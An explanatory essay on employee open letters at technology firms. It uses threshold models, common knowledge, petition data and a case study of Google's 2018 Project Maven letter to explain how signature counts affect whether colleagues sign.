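# Employee open letters as worker coordination at technology firms

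## What an employee open letter is and why each signature depends on the others

An employee open letter is a written demand or statement that workers at one or more companies sign and share beyond its addressee, with the rest of the staff, the press or the general public. The addressee is usually a chief executive or a board, but need not be an employer. *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had signed a letter to the United States government. They asked the government to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC11, 2026).

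Technology workers who protest on ethical grounds most often do so by letter. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) classified 150 such protests from an archive of press reports and counted 73 letters and petitions, 13 assemblies, 11 protest strikes and 9 new institutions such as unions. The archive draws mainly on English-language news and leans towards office staff, so it probably overstates the share of protests that seek publicity, as open letters do.

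Three letters from AI developers show how widely the form varies. The signature count in the last column of the table is the number of signers displayed at a given moment, named or anonymous.

| Letter | Date | Addressee | Demand | Signature count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google letter on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone video | April 2018 | Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | Cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology | More than 3,100 on 4 April; later about 4,000 |
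| OpenAI staff letter | 20 November 2023 | The board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT | Resign and reinstate Sam Altman, the chief executive whom the board had dismissed | 747 of 770 employees by the end of the day |
| Right-to-warn letter | 4 June 2024 | Companies developing advanced AI | Commit to four principles protecting employees who raise concerns about risk | 13, of whom 6 were anonymous |

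*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported the earlier Google figure while the letter was still circulating inside the company, and Boag and colleagues give the later one. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) attributes the OpenAI figure to unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter.

### Complaints, union petitions, strikes and leaks

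A private complaint goes to a manager or a personnel department, and no one else has to hear about it. Employees who complain this way cannot tell how many colleagues have raised the same concern, and the company can answer each of them separately. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* objects to confidentiality agreements that limited its signers to this channel, keeping them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

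Workers who petition for a union want the employer to recognise a lasting body that will bargain for them. When employees of the publishing platform Medium formed a union in February 2021, more than 70% of those eligible signed cards for it. An open letter creates no such body and needs no majority, but it may still lead to a union. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that social activism at work builds solidarity among the employees who take part and brings them into conflict with management, and that labour activism among professionals develops from this solidarity and conflict.

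The Google employees who walked out in November 2018 withheld their work, as strikers do, using what Logic, a technology magazine, called "the oldest tactic of the labor movement". People who sign an open letter keep working, and some organisers regard this as the letter's main weakness. Collective Action in Tech, the group behind the archive that Boag and colleagues used, says open letters have contributed to some victories but argues that they have generally failed to win concessions, because they do not threaten a company's income and managers can ignore or counter bad publicity.

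One person can leak confidential information alone. OnLabor's *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power* gives the example of Frances Haugen, whose disclosures to the Wall Street Journal in 2021 became known as the Facebook Files. An open letter needs several people to sign it, but it can state their opinion without revealing anything confidential. The right-to-warn signers accepted that anyone reporting a risk should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but they wanted protection for employees who released it after other processes had failed.

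### Leaving and complaining

Workers who dislike what their employer is doing can also leave. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit and voice* (2008), called withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship "exit" and trying to improve it through communication "voice". He did not treat them as mutually exclusive. An open letter is a form of voice, but its signers can add the prospect of exit. OpenAI's staff did this when they wrote that they "may choose to resign" (quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*).

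Hirschman argued that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, according to Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine. How much more depends on the worker's outside option, meaning what she would have after leaving, such as a job offer elsewhere. An engineer with another offer loses little by resigning, while one who has yet to receive her shares in the company may lose a great deal, and her manager knows it. Only the first engineer can make a credible threat to resign, meaning one her manager believes because carrying it out would be in her interest.

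Actual departures can make a letter less likely. If the most discontented employees resign one at a time, the people most likely to start a letter are no longer there.

Hirschman originally thought of exit as generally costless, except where loyalty held people back, and of voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money. That contrast fits a shopper changing brands better than an employee changing jobs, since leaving a job is often a burden too. His point about voice still applies at work, where only some of the people who stand to gain from a letter bear the burden of complaining.

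### Who gains and who takes the risk

If the employer makes a concession, meaning it grants all or part of what the letter asked for, everyone who wanted the change benefits. For example, a company's promise not to punish critics would protect employees who had stayed silent as well as those who had signed.

The danger, by contrast, falls on those who put themselves forward. Retaliation, the punishment of a worker for signing or organising, can range from a lost promotion to dismissal. It was among the most common risks that organisers described in interviews with 29 technology workers for *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), along with conflict between co-workers and emotional burnout. Workers also judge the danger by what they see happen to others, whatever the employer's reasons were. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026), Korbak, Wang and Balesni said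 that communications around their dismissal from OpenAI had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals.

Both the gain and the danger depend on how many people sign. Half the engineering staff can make a demand that is harder to refuse than one from six people, and the company can dismiss the six far more easily. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001), a book about how groups coordinate, likewise says that people are more willing to join a political protest when many others do, perhaps because success is then more likely and arrest less so. Numbers do not protect everyone equally, however. Collective Action in Tech warns that employees who speak to journalists on behalf of a campaign are particularly exposed to reprisals, and a long list of names does little to hide them.

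An employee deciding whether to sign therefore has to guess what her colleagues will do. Her expected participation is the number of colleagues she believes will sign or act. Her threshold is the number of other signers she needs to see or expect before she signs. Chwe describes three groups with different thresholds. Militants will join a protest with only a few others, moderates wait until many have joined and taking part seems reasonable, and hangers-on just want to be in a big crowd. The distribution of thresholds across a workforce determines whether a letter grows or stalls.

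Some employees will instead free ride, which means staying out because enough others seem likely to act without them. A free rider may want the concession as much as any signer, but she expects to get it anyway and sees no point in taking a risk for it. Chwe distinguishes free riding from a coordination problem, in which each person wants to take part provided that others do. Information alone can solve a coordination problem, but free riding calls for changing people's motives, for example through the disapproval of colleagues who will remember who helped.

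The distinction matters when deciding whether to display a signature count, because a rising count encourages people who are waiting for others to sign but gives free riders another reason not to. At OpenAI, employees kept signing after a majority had signed, until only 23 names were missing. Free riders would have stopped much earlier, so most of the staff do not seem to have been free riding. But the late signatures are weak evidence that those employees agreed with the letter. Once nearly everyone has signed, the missing names attract attention, and an employee who disagrees may sign to avoid explaining herself.

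Some people also enjoy taking part. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman discussed situations in which the burden of voice becomes a benefit. An employee who would be glad to have stood with her colleagues has a reason to sign, because she would not get that satisfaction from free riding.

### An office where everyone agrees and nobody speaks

A manager moves the weekly meeting to five o'clock on Friday, and all eight employees dislike the change. Each would object if at least two others did, but not otherwise, because a lone objector would look difficult and the manager would ignore her. At each meeting, every employee sees seven silent colleagues and concludes that they do not mind. If two people spoke up, the other six would follow, but nobody wants to be one of the first two.

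Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for this kind of mistake, in which people are badly wrong about what others believe. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation while 72% believed that most white people in their area favoured it. People can also overestimate how many others agree with them. Boag and colleagues cite the labour organiser Jane McAlevey's warning that many activists think they are winning people over when they are only talking to those who already agree. Silence in an office may hide agreement, as it does among the eight, or mean that most people are content.

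Now suppose that, in separate private conversations, one of the eight asks each colleague whether they object, then goes back and tells each one that everybody does. All eight now know this, but they may still say nothing, because those who were told don't know that the others were told too. Each may still think the others feel alone and will keep quiet, so she keeps quiet as well.

The office lacks common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* suggests that David Hume was perhaps the first to connect this with coordination, when he argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if all of them know what behaviour to expect from one another. Chwe points out that two people who catch each other's eye when something happens get all the layers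 of knowledge at once. This answers the common objection that real people do not reason through endless layers of "she knows that I know", since they seldom have to.

An email sent with every address visible lets each recipient see who else received it, while the same email sent by blind copy does not. If the organiser among the eight writes to all of them together and names everyone who objects, each can expect the others to speak, even though nobody's opinion of Friday meetings has changed.

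She could also collect conditional pledges, which are promises to sign or act that take effect only if a stated number of others promise too. Each of the eight could safely promise to object if two others promised the same, because no one would end up objecting alone.

### What a list of signatures can do

A signature list can inform colleagues, inform management, and make support common knowledge. Which of these it does depends on who sees the list and who knows that others have seen it.

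An organiser can tell colleagues the running total of signatures in one-to-one conversations. A hesitant employee who had expected twenty signers and hears that there are two hundred will revise her guess. The organisers also learn how much support they have. Boag and colleagues describe the "structure tests" that unions use, in which organisers ask for a small act, such as signing a petition, and compare the response by floor or team before they show their strength in public. Organisers can do all this without management knowing. But an employee who hears the total separately doesn't know which of her colleagues have heard it too, just as someone who receives a blind copy of an email can't see who else was blind-copied.

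To inform management, employees need only deliver a list of signatures to the chief executive. From it, management can learn how many people object and, if it includes names, who might leave and whom to punish. The rest of the staff learn nothing from the list, so it brings in no new signers. It is also of little use if management doubts that the names are real. In *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Associated Press said it could not independently confirm that every signature on the OpenAI letter came from an employee. Organisers can address this doubt with verified signatures, which they publish only after someone has checked that the signer works or worked at the company. They need not make the signer's name public.

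Support becomes common knowledge when everyone can see the list of signatures and knows that everyone else can see it too. The organisers of a February 2026 letter from Google and OpenAI employees about military uses of AI argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. This strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", they said, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They wanted the letter "to create shared understanding and solidarity", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a 2023 declaration by scientists, executives and public figures rather than an employee letter, also explicitly aimed to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

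Some experimental evidence suggests that this effect is distinct from informing people. CASBS, a social-science research centre at Stanford, describes a field study by Arias of a radio soap opera about violence against women. Villagers who heard it alone at home, on a CD player, did not significantly change their attitudes, but it had an effect when played over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. The study measured attitudes rather than willingness to sign anything, and people who listen together may also talk afterwards, so it is stronger evidence for the general idea than for any prediction about letters.

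People in authority can benefit by preventing a grievance from becoming common knowledge. Chwe recalls that people rioted in Egypt in 1977 after the government tried to raise the price of bread. Later the government gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly mixed in cheaper flour. People could notice the smaller loaves without being sure that others had noticed too. An employer who introduces an unpopular policy one team at a time may gain the same advantage, even unintentionally.

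Publishing a list of signatures also has a drawback for organisers, because a small number becomes as widely known as a large one. When Axios reported on the February 2026 letter, just over 160 people from Google had signed, while Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000. Those who had not signed would have included people who disagreed, people who were afraid and people who had never seen the letter. Readers could not tell these groups apart from the count, and a hesitant employee who assumed they were all opponents would have become less likely to sign than before the list appeared.

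## Estimating how many must sign before hesitant colleagues join

The number of signatures needed to bring in hesitant colleagues differs from firm to firm, because people differ in how many others must sign before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that the final count depends on exactly how these thresholds are spread across a group, so two groups with almost the same average threshold can behave in opposite ways.

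### A firm of 100 people

Granovetter meant his model to cover any choice between two options whose advantages and disadvantages depend on how many others choose each. His main example was a crowd deciding whether to riot, but he also listed strikes, and signing an open letter fits just as well.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees, all of whom can see the signature count. One employee will sign even if nobody else does, so her threshold is 0. Another will sign once one colleague has, so his threshold is 1, and so on up to 99, with one employee at each threshold. The employee with threshold 0 signs, which raises the count to 1, so the employee with threshold 1 signs too. The count is now 2, so the employee with threshold 2 signs, and this continues until all 100 have signed.

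If the employee with threshold 1 leaves and her replacement has a threshold of 2, the letter ends with only one signature. The employee with threshold 0 still signs, but everyone else needs to see at least two signatures first. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. He imagined newspapers making this mistake about his two crowds. A manager who saw only the final counts would make it too, concluding that one workforce was in revolt and the other had one unhappy employee. Organisers can also make it if they take a failed letter as proof that their colleagues disagreed with it.

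The calculation works for any spread of thresholds. Measure thresholds as shares of the workforce, let *F*(*x*) be the share of employees whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have signed after *t* rounds. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

because in each round everyone whose threshold the current count satisfies will sign. The letter stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, put the condition for unanimity in terms of numbers: at every count short of the whole group, the people willing to sign at that count must outnumber the count itself. They add an extreme case. If all 100 employees have a threshold of 1, they are far keener on average than the staff in Granovetter's example, yet nobody signs because nobody will go first.

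Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve, with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was below about 12.2, the count never exceeded about six. Just above 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. A wider spread adds both reluctant and eager people, but the eager ones get the letter started. A firm whose staff differ sharply over a letter can therefore produce more signatures than one where everybody is mildly cautious.

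Chance also affects how many people sign. If a very large company has thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, organisers start a separate letter in each office of 100 people, and each office is a random sample of the company, about 37% of offices will have nobody willing to sign first. Another 14% will have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. By Granovetter's calculation, then, about half the letters will end with one signature or none because of who happens to work in each office, not because of the company's policies or the letter's wording.

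Real letters are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko note that Granovetter did not test his model empirically, and that the people in it follow their thresholds with perfect consistency. When Macy and Evtushenko added a little randomness to each person's choice, their simulations became much more predictable. At the lower of the two noise levels they mainly used, an employee with a 2% threshold still has a 45% chance of signing in any round when only 1% have signed, so a gap of one person would seldom stop a letter for long.

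Chwe (1999), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, also concluded that the simple model overstates fragility, but for a different reason. In Granovetter's model, information flows only from early actors to later ones. But if two employees with thresholds of 2 can talk to each other and to the first signer, all three can sign together.

Randomness is much less likely to lead someone to sign when the gap is wide. At the same noise level, an employee who needs the count to rise by 30 percentage points has about a one in 400 chance of signing in a given round. In a workforce of thousands, a few such signatures may still set off an unexpected letter, but organisers can hardly rely on them.

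### Looking for the gap in advance

Before publishing a letter, an organiser can privately ask colleagues how many others would have to sign before they would, and look for wide gaps between the answers. Suppose the answers in a firm of 100 are as follows.

| Answer | Employees | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Would sign alone | 5 | 5 |
| Needs 5 others | 10 | 15 |
| Needs 10 others | 15 | 30 |
| Needs 40 others | 20 | 50 |
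| Needs 50 others | 30 | 80 |
| Would never sign | 20 | – |

The count would climb from 5 to 15 to 30 and then stop, because the next 20 people each need 40 others to sign. But if 11 of those 20 signed at the same moment, each would have 40 others, made up of the 30 existing signers and the other ten. With the count at 41, the remaining nine would sign, and the 30 employees who need 50 others would follow. In this firm the organiser needs 41 signatures to bring in most of the hesitant, and she should spend her time on the 20 people in the middle rather than on the five enthusiasts. Conditional pledges suit this task because none of the 11 has to sign before the rest.

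The answers may be unreliable. A colleague risks nothing by telling a friendly organiser that she would sign after 40 others, and she may not know what she would do on the day.

Whether an employee signs also depends on who else has signed. In an example adapted from Granovetter, an employee in an office of 100 will sign once half the office has, and 48 people have signed. If she weighs everyone equally, she waits. But if 15 of her 20 friends in the office have signed and she counts each friend twice, the signers have a weight of 63 (15 friends counted twice plus 33 others) out of 120, or 52.5%, and she signs. An organiser who knew only the number of signatures would have predicted that she would wait.

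### Hiding the count, showing it live or releasing it in batches

If organisers hide the count, employees must decide based on how many others they expect to sign. In the firm with thresholds from 0 to 99, if everyone expects 30 others to sign, the 31 employees with thresholds of 30 or lower sign and the other 69 do not. The result is the same in the firm with nobody at threshold 1, because employees cannot see the count of one that would have stopped them. Hiding the count therefore helps when people expect more signatures than the letter has in its first hours, but it hurts when they are too pessimistic, because they have no count to correct their expectations.

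A live count shows employees how many colleagues have signed, so they no longer have to guess. With the count, the letter reaches 100 signatures at one firm but stops at one signature at the other.

Organisers who release signatures in batches collect the first ones privately and publish them together. In the firm with the gap, they could start with the employee with threshold 0 and the two with threshold 2. Each of the two would be signing with two others, which meets their threshold. Once the organisers published a count of three, the employee with threshold 3 would sign, then the employee with threshold 4, and so on.

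| How employees learn the count | Final count with thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Final count with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, and everyone expects nobody else to sign | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden, and everyone expects 30 others to sign | 31 | 31 |
| Live from the first signature | 100 | 1 |
| Live after three people sign together | 100 | 100 |

Showing signatures in batches slows the letter down. If organisers update the count only once a day in the firm with thresholds from 0 to 99, each update brings in one more person, so collecting all 100 signatures takes 100 days, while a live count might take an afternoon. Thresholds in a real firm would be more bunched together, so the delay would be shorter, but management could still use it to respond. A sensible compromise is to hold back the first batch until it is large enough, then show each later signature as it arrives.

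*Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) offers some theoretical support for publishing signatures in batches. In its model, people fall into stages, from initial adopters through followers to late adopters. Communication helps them coordinate only by informing each stage about the earlier ones and by creating common knowledge within each stage. Later signers can learn about earlier ones from a published batch, and members of the same batch can learn about one another through a meeting or group message before publication.

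### Three people in a line

A live count of signatures cannot help when everyone is waiting for everyone else to sign. For example, Anna, Ben and Carla sit in a row, and each talks only to those at adjacent desks. Each is willing to sign a letter only if all three do. Ben talks to both others, so he knows that all three are willing.

Anna knows that Ben is willing but knows nothing about Carla. If Carla were unwilling, Ben would not sign, and Anna would have signed without enough co-signers. Anna therefore holds back, and so does Carla, who knows nothing about Anna. Ben realizes this, so he does not sign either, even though he knows that both of the others want to. If Ben asks the three of them to say aloud, together, whether they are willing, they can all sign at once.

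This simplifies the networks in Chwe's 1999 paper. One of his examples resembles the position of an organiser who has promised confidentiality. Two employees each tell her that they would act if one other person did, and she feels the same. She now knows that all three are willing, but neither employee has heard whether anyone else is, so neither acts. She knows they won't, so she can't use what she has learned until she is free to share it.

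Chwe gives a larger example in *Rational Ritual*, in which four people will each act only if at least two others do. If they stand in a square and talk only to their two neighbours, each knows of three willing people, including herself. Nobody acts, because no one can tell what her neighbours have heard from the person opposite. If three of them all talk to one another and the fourth talks to just one of the three, those three act. Both arrangements involve four conversations, but only in the second do some people's contacts also talk to each other.

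Close-knit teams are therefore a promising place to start a letter, but they may be a poor means of spreading it. When Chwe simulated groups of 30 people who all had the same threshold, ties between close friends worked better if the threshold was low, and scattered ties between acquaintances worked better if it was high. Six teammates who eat lunch together can quickly assure one another that all six will sign, but they can't assure anyone that 200 people will.

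Chwe assumes that people act only when they are certain that enough others will join them. Most employees would need less certainty. Liddell and DeDeo (2015), in *Common Knowledge on Networks*, compared his rule with two simpler ones in simulated networks of 100 people. Under the "contagion" rule, people copy what enough of their contacts have just done. Under the "egoist" rule, people act if enough of their contacts are willing, and assume those contacts also know that enough people are willing. Ben would sign under the egoist rule, but he might be the only one who does.

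Participation spread fairly evenly through the simulated networks under contagion but was very unequal under the common-knowledge rule. Under that rule, the people who took part most often had contacts who knew one another and were well placed in the network. If employees reason in something like this way, a letter that relies on private assurances will tend to miss remote staff, recent hires and anyone else whose few contacts at work do not know each other, and their missing signatures would be weak evidence of their opinions.

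A few private assurances can be worse than none. In Barberà and Jackson's (2016) theoretical model of revolts, people may coordinate when they know either very little or a great deal about each other's preferences. But when each person knows only whether a few others are willing, the only stable outcome can be that nobody acts.

### Weighing the gain against the risk

Thresholds come from somewhere. Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the point at which the benefits she sees in acting begin to exceed the costs, and he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. For an employee considering a letter, a simple version of the comparison is to sign if

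*p* × *G* + *V* > *q* × *L*

where *p* is the amount by which her own signature raises the chance of a concession and *G* is what the concession would be worth to her. *V* is the value she places on speaking, including the satisfaction of standing with colleagues and the relief of not having to explain a missing name. On the other side, *q* is the chance of retaliation and *L* is what she would lose by it.

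Suppose the concession is worth $5,000 to her and her signature makes it one-tenth of a percentage point more likely, for an expected gain of $5. She would also pay $1,500 to have spoken, and being dismissed would cost her $40,000, so she signs only if the chance of dismissal is below about 3.8%. Nearly all of her benefit from signing comes from speaking, as it will for most people whose names alone are unlikely to change the outcome. A famous engineer whose signature might sway the board could have a much larger *p*.

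That chance depends on how many others sign. If management will dismiss at most ten signers, because it cannot spare more, and picks them at random, each person's risk is 50% among 20 signers, 5% among 200 and 0.5% among 2,000. The employee's expected loss falls from $20,000 to $2,000 to $200. It drops below $1,505 at 266 signers, including her, so her threshold is 265 others.

A longer list makes each signer safer because of the limit of ten dismissals. If management were willing to dismiss 5% of signers regardless of the number, each signer's risk would stay the same. A limit is plausible for dismissals because the company has to replace the people it loses. It is less plausible for milder retaliation, since managers can quietly pass over many signers for promotion without much immediate harm to the company. An employee who fears this should be less reassured by a high count.

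It is also unrealistic to assume that management chooses whom to dismiss at random, because it can usually find out who wrote the letter, who spoke about it at the staff meeting and whose names appeared first. It might, for example, dismiss five organisers and then pick five of the remaining signers at random.

| Signers | Everyone's risk if management picks ten at random | Organisers' risk if management dismisses them first | Other signers' risk if management dismisses organisers first |
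|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| 200 | 5% | 100% | 2.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 0.25% |

The organisers gain nothing from the extra signatures, while everyone else becomes safer than under random dismissal. The employee with a threshold of 265 would need only 137 others. A company that singles out organisers may make a letter already circulating easier to sign, though it also gives people a strong reason not to start another.

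A large final count may not protect early signers. If management picks the ten people it punishes from the first 20 names, each of those 20 has a 50% risk even if 2,000 people eventually sign. The first signers therefore need either a strong desire to speak or little to lose, for instance because they could get a good job elsewhere. Organisers can reduce the danger by publishing the first names as a batch and listing all names alphabetically, so that nobody outside the organising group can see who signed first. This does little to protect the organisers themselves, since somebody has to collect the names.

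### What petitions show about visible counts

Public petitions provide some evidence on whether people respond to a signature count. In an experiment reported in *Social information and political participation on the internet*, Margetts, John and colleagues (2011) found that people were more likely to join an online petition if they knew that more than a million others already had. Almost all employers have far fewer staff than that, and the finding does not show how a count of 40 would affect employees in a firm of 100.

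*Petition Growth and Success Rates* (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013) is an observational study from the Oxford Internet Institute that covers many more petitions. The researchers recorded daily signature counts for 8,326 petitions on the British prime minister's website between February 2009 and March 2011. The government promised an official response to any petition with 500 signatures. Only 534 petitions, or 6%, reached that number, 230 of them on the day they opened. Half of the successful petitions got there within about two days, and just 31 took more than 30 days.

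Petitions with an extra 100 signatures on the first day tended to have a final total about 4% higher, after allowing for the subject and the day of the week. This correlation doesn't show that people signed because others had, since a popular cause would have both a good first day and a good final total even if nobody looked at the count. The researchers offer two explanations for the importance of the first day. Later signers may have responded to the number of earlier ones, or the petition may have spread fast through the organiser's contacts and then run out of people to reach.

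A later study of the site that replaced it supports the explanation based on reach. For *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013) collected hourly counts for 19,789 petitions and found that half had only one signature. Just 0.1% reached the 100,000 needed for a debate in Parliament, and on average those had to gain about 3,000 in their first ten hours. If many people had been waiting for a certain count, growth should have started slowly and sped up as the count passed their thresholds, but even the hourly counts showed no slow start. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that signing takes so little effort that many people have low thresholds, and that an organiser's main difficulty is telling those people about the petition in time.

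A later change to the same site created a natural experiment. In March 2012 the government began listing on the homepage the six petitions that had gained the most signatures in the past hour. *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before the change with the three months after. The site averaged 9,500 signatures a day before and 9,300 after, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

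Signatures did become more concentrated. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every petition has the same number of signatures and approaches 1 when a single petition has them all, rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The researchers calculated that the largest possible rise was about 0.04, because only about a fifth of active visits to the site passed through the homepage. Many of those who saw the list seem to have come to sign something and chosen a popular petition instead of another one.

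The display moved signatures between petitions without increasing the total, so there is little reason to expect that a similar one would persuade more employees to sign a letter. Hundreds of petitions competed for attention on the government's site, whereas employees usually have only one letter to sign or not. The result may be more relevant when two groups of colleagues circulate rival letters, since the one that leads early could draw signatures from the other.

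### A protest that more people expected and fewer attended

In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) found an effect in the opposite direction. They studied university students in Hong Kong before a pro-democracy march in 2016. The students first reported whether they planned to attend and guessed how many others would, and they were paid for accurate guesses. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen group how many of their fellow students actually planned to attend. Afterwards, they asked all the students whether they had gone.

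Students became less likely to attend when they learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought, and more likely when they learned it would be lower. This is the pattern expected under free riding, and the opposite of what happens in Granovetter's firm, where each additional participant can only bring in more.

The experiment is strong evidence of causation because the information was randomly assigned. It is less clear how far the result applies to open letters. The march was a lawful annual event, so a student risked less by joining a small crowd than an employee does by signing a letter with few names. Nobody published the names of those who stayed home. In an office, colleagues notice whose names are missing from a letter, which may be one reason the OpenAI count kept rising hour by hour.

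The petition data also contain a hint of free riding. On the prime minister's website, growth tended to slow once a petition passed 500 signatures, the number that guaranteed a response. On the later site, petitions rarely grew much beyond 100,000. Supporters may have concluded that more signatures were unnecessary, or organisers may have stopped promoting the petition. Either way, signatures are likely to slow once they reach an announced target, so organisers who want as many names as possible would do better not to announce a low one.

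A rising count can reassure frightened colleagues, but it can also give free riders a reason not to sign. Knowing which group is larger in her firm is therefore more useful to an organiser than any average from a petition site. If most of the hesitant colleagues are afraid, she should publicise the total. If most think the letter will succeed anyway, she would do better to tell each of them why their signature matters, perhaps because nobody else in their department has signed.

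### Why signing a petition differs from signing against an employer

Signing a petition to the government takes a minute or two and carries almost no risk. On the later British site, only the petition's creator appeared by name. In the signing rule, *q* × *L* is therefore close to zero, and a higher count can affect the decision only through the gain and the value of speaking. In a letter to an employer, a higher count also lowers the risk. The petition experiments don't measure this effect, so they may well understate how much a count matters to frightened employees.

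Studies of online petitions may overstate how much early attention matters to a letter at a small firm. A petition can draw on millions of strangers, and if 99% of them ignore it, the rest may still be enough. A firm of 100 has only 100 possible signers, and its organisers can speak to all of them. The ten-hour race for attention on a petition site might have a close equivalent in a company of 100,000, but not in a small office, where anyone who missed the letter in the morning will probably hear about it at lunch.

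People also learn less from a signature that takes little effort or risk. Barberà and Jackson argue that protests help to mobilise a population because taking part requires effort or risk, so a large crowd shows how many people will act. Easier forms of communication, such as social media, may not show this. If 60 of 100 employees supported a demand in an anonymous poll, their colleagues would learn that the demand was popular, but not how many of the 60 would sign a letter that their manager could see.

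## Choosing a demand the employer can grant: Google and Project Maven, 2018

In 2018 Google employees asked the company to cancel its Pentagon contract for Project Maven and to adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. By early June Google had decided to let the contract lapse and had published a weaker policy than the employees had asked for, which it kept until February 2025.

### A contract few employees had heard of

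The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than human analysts could watch. According to Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, it wanted software that could identify vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories and track people as they came and went.

Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017. It worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, an arrangement The Intercept (2018) described as an attempt to conceal the deal. Google never announced the contract. In emails from that September, published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Aileen Black, a member of Google's sales staff, told colleagues that the news would eventually get out and asked, "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?"

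Some employees objected from the start. One of the campaign's organisers, under the pseudonym Kim, described what these employees did in an interview with Ben Tarnoff, which Collective Action in Tech adapted from Jacobin magazine. People from several teams took their concerns to official channels and to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. The personnel and ethics-compliance departments dismissed them. The group then described the project in a post on Google's internal social network, where readers could see each other's comments. Most comments were hostile to the project, and many challenged Greene directly when she defended it. The group had not expected so much support, and it persuaded them to help write an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive.

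Most staff outside the cloud division did not know about the contract until February 2018, five months after Google signed it, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Gulf Times. Gizmodo made the contract public in early March. According to Tarnoff's *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, the letter began to circulate in February. The New York Times published it on 4 April, so employees had at least a month to sign before outsiders could read the text.

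### Two demands and about 4,000 signatures

The letter ended with two numbered requests, which Global News reproduced in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. The first was "Cancel this project immediately." The second was for Google to write, publish and enforce a clear policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

Greene had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that once Google delivered it, the military could easily use it to help with both. They also warned that the contract would damage Google's ability to compete for talent, which could worry an executive who saw nothing wrong with the work.

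The early figures in this table are Kim's recollections, and the later ones come from press reports.

| Time | New signatures | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| First night | 100 | 100 |
| Within 24 hours | 900 | 1,000 |
| Same day, after a company meeting | 500 to 600 | 1,500 to 1,600 |
| Next day | 1,000 | 2,500 to 2,600 |
| 4 April 2018 | 500 to 600 | More than 3,100 |
| Mid-May 2018 | Over 800 | Nearly 4,000 |

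If these figures are right, the letter gained most of its signatures in about three days, and then signing slowed sharply, much as it did for successful petitions on the British government's sites. Signing picked up again after the press published the letter. Some of the later signers may have first heard of the letter from a newspaper, and others may have reacted to new revelations about the contract.

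Reports in June put the number of signers at over 4,000, which Bloomberg estimated at roughly 5% of full-time staff. On the same basis, the 3,100 signers of early April made up about 4%. Both percentages exclude Google's temporary and contract workers, who outnumbered its full-time employees by March 2019, according to Tarnoff. Collective Action in Tech gives a higher final count of nearly 5,000. The signers were a small minority by any of these counts, though Shane and Wakabayashi reported that they included dozens of senior engineers.

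Kim does not say whether undecided employees could read the names before signing. Signers did have an announcement list, where they heard about other ways to help. One group of organisers also made a profile picture that supporters could use on the internal social network. An employee who saw it beside three teammates' names would know that they were supporters, which a company-wide total could not show.

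A company spokesman said that most of the signatures dated from before Google had a chance to explain the project, according to a New York Times extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Whether he was right depends on what counts as explaining. Greene had answered critics before the letter was written, since it quotes her. When she spoke again at the company meeting, only about a third of the 3,100 had signed, by Kim's figures. But more than 80% had signed by the time Google held its longer discussions of the project a couple of weeks later.

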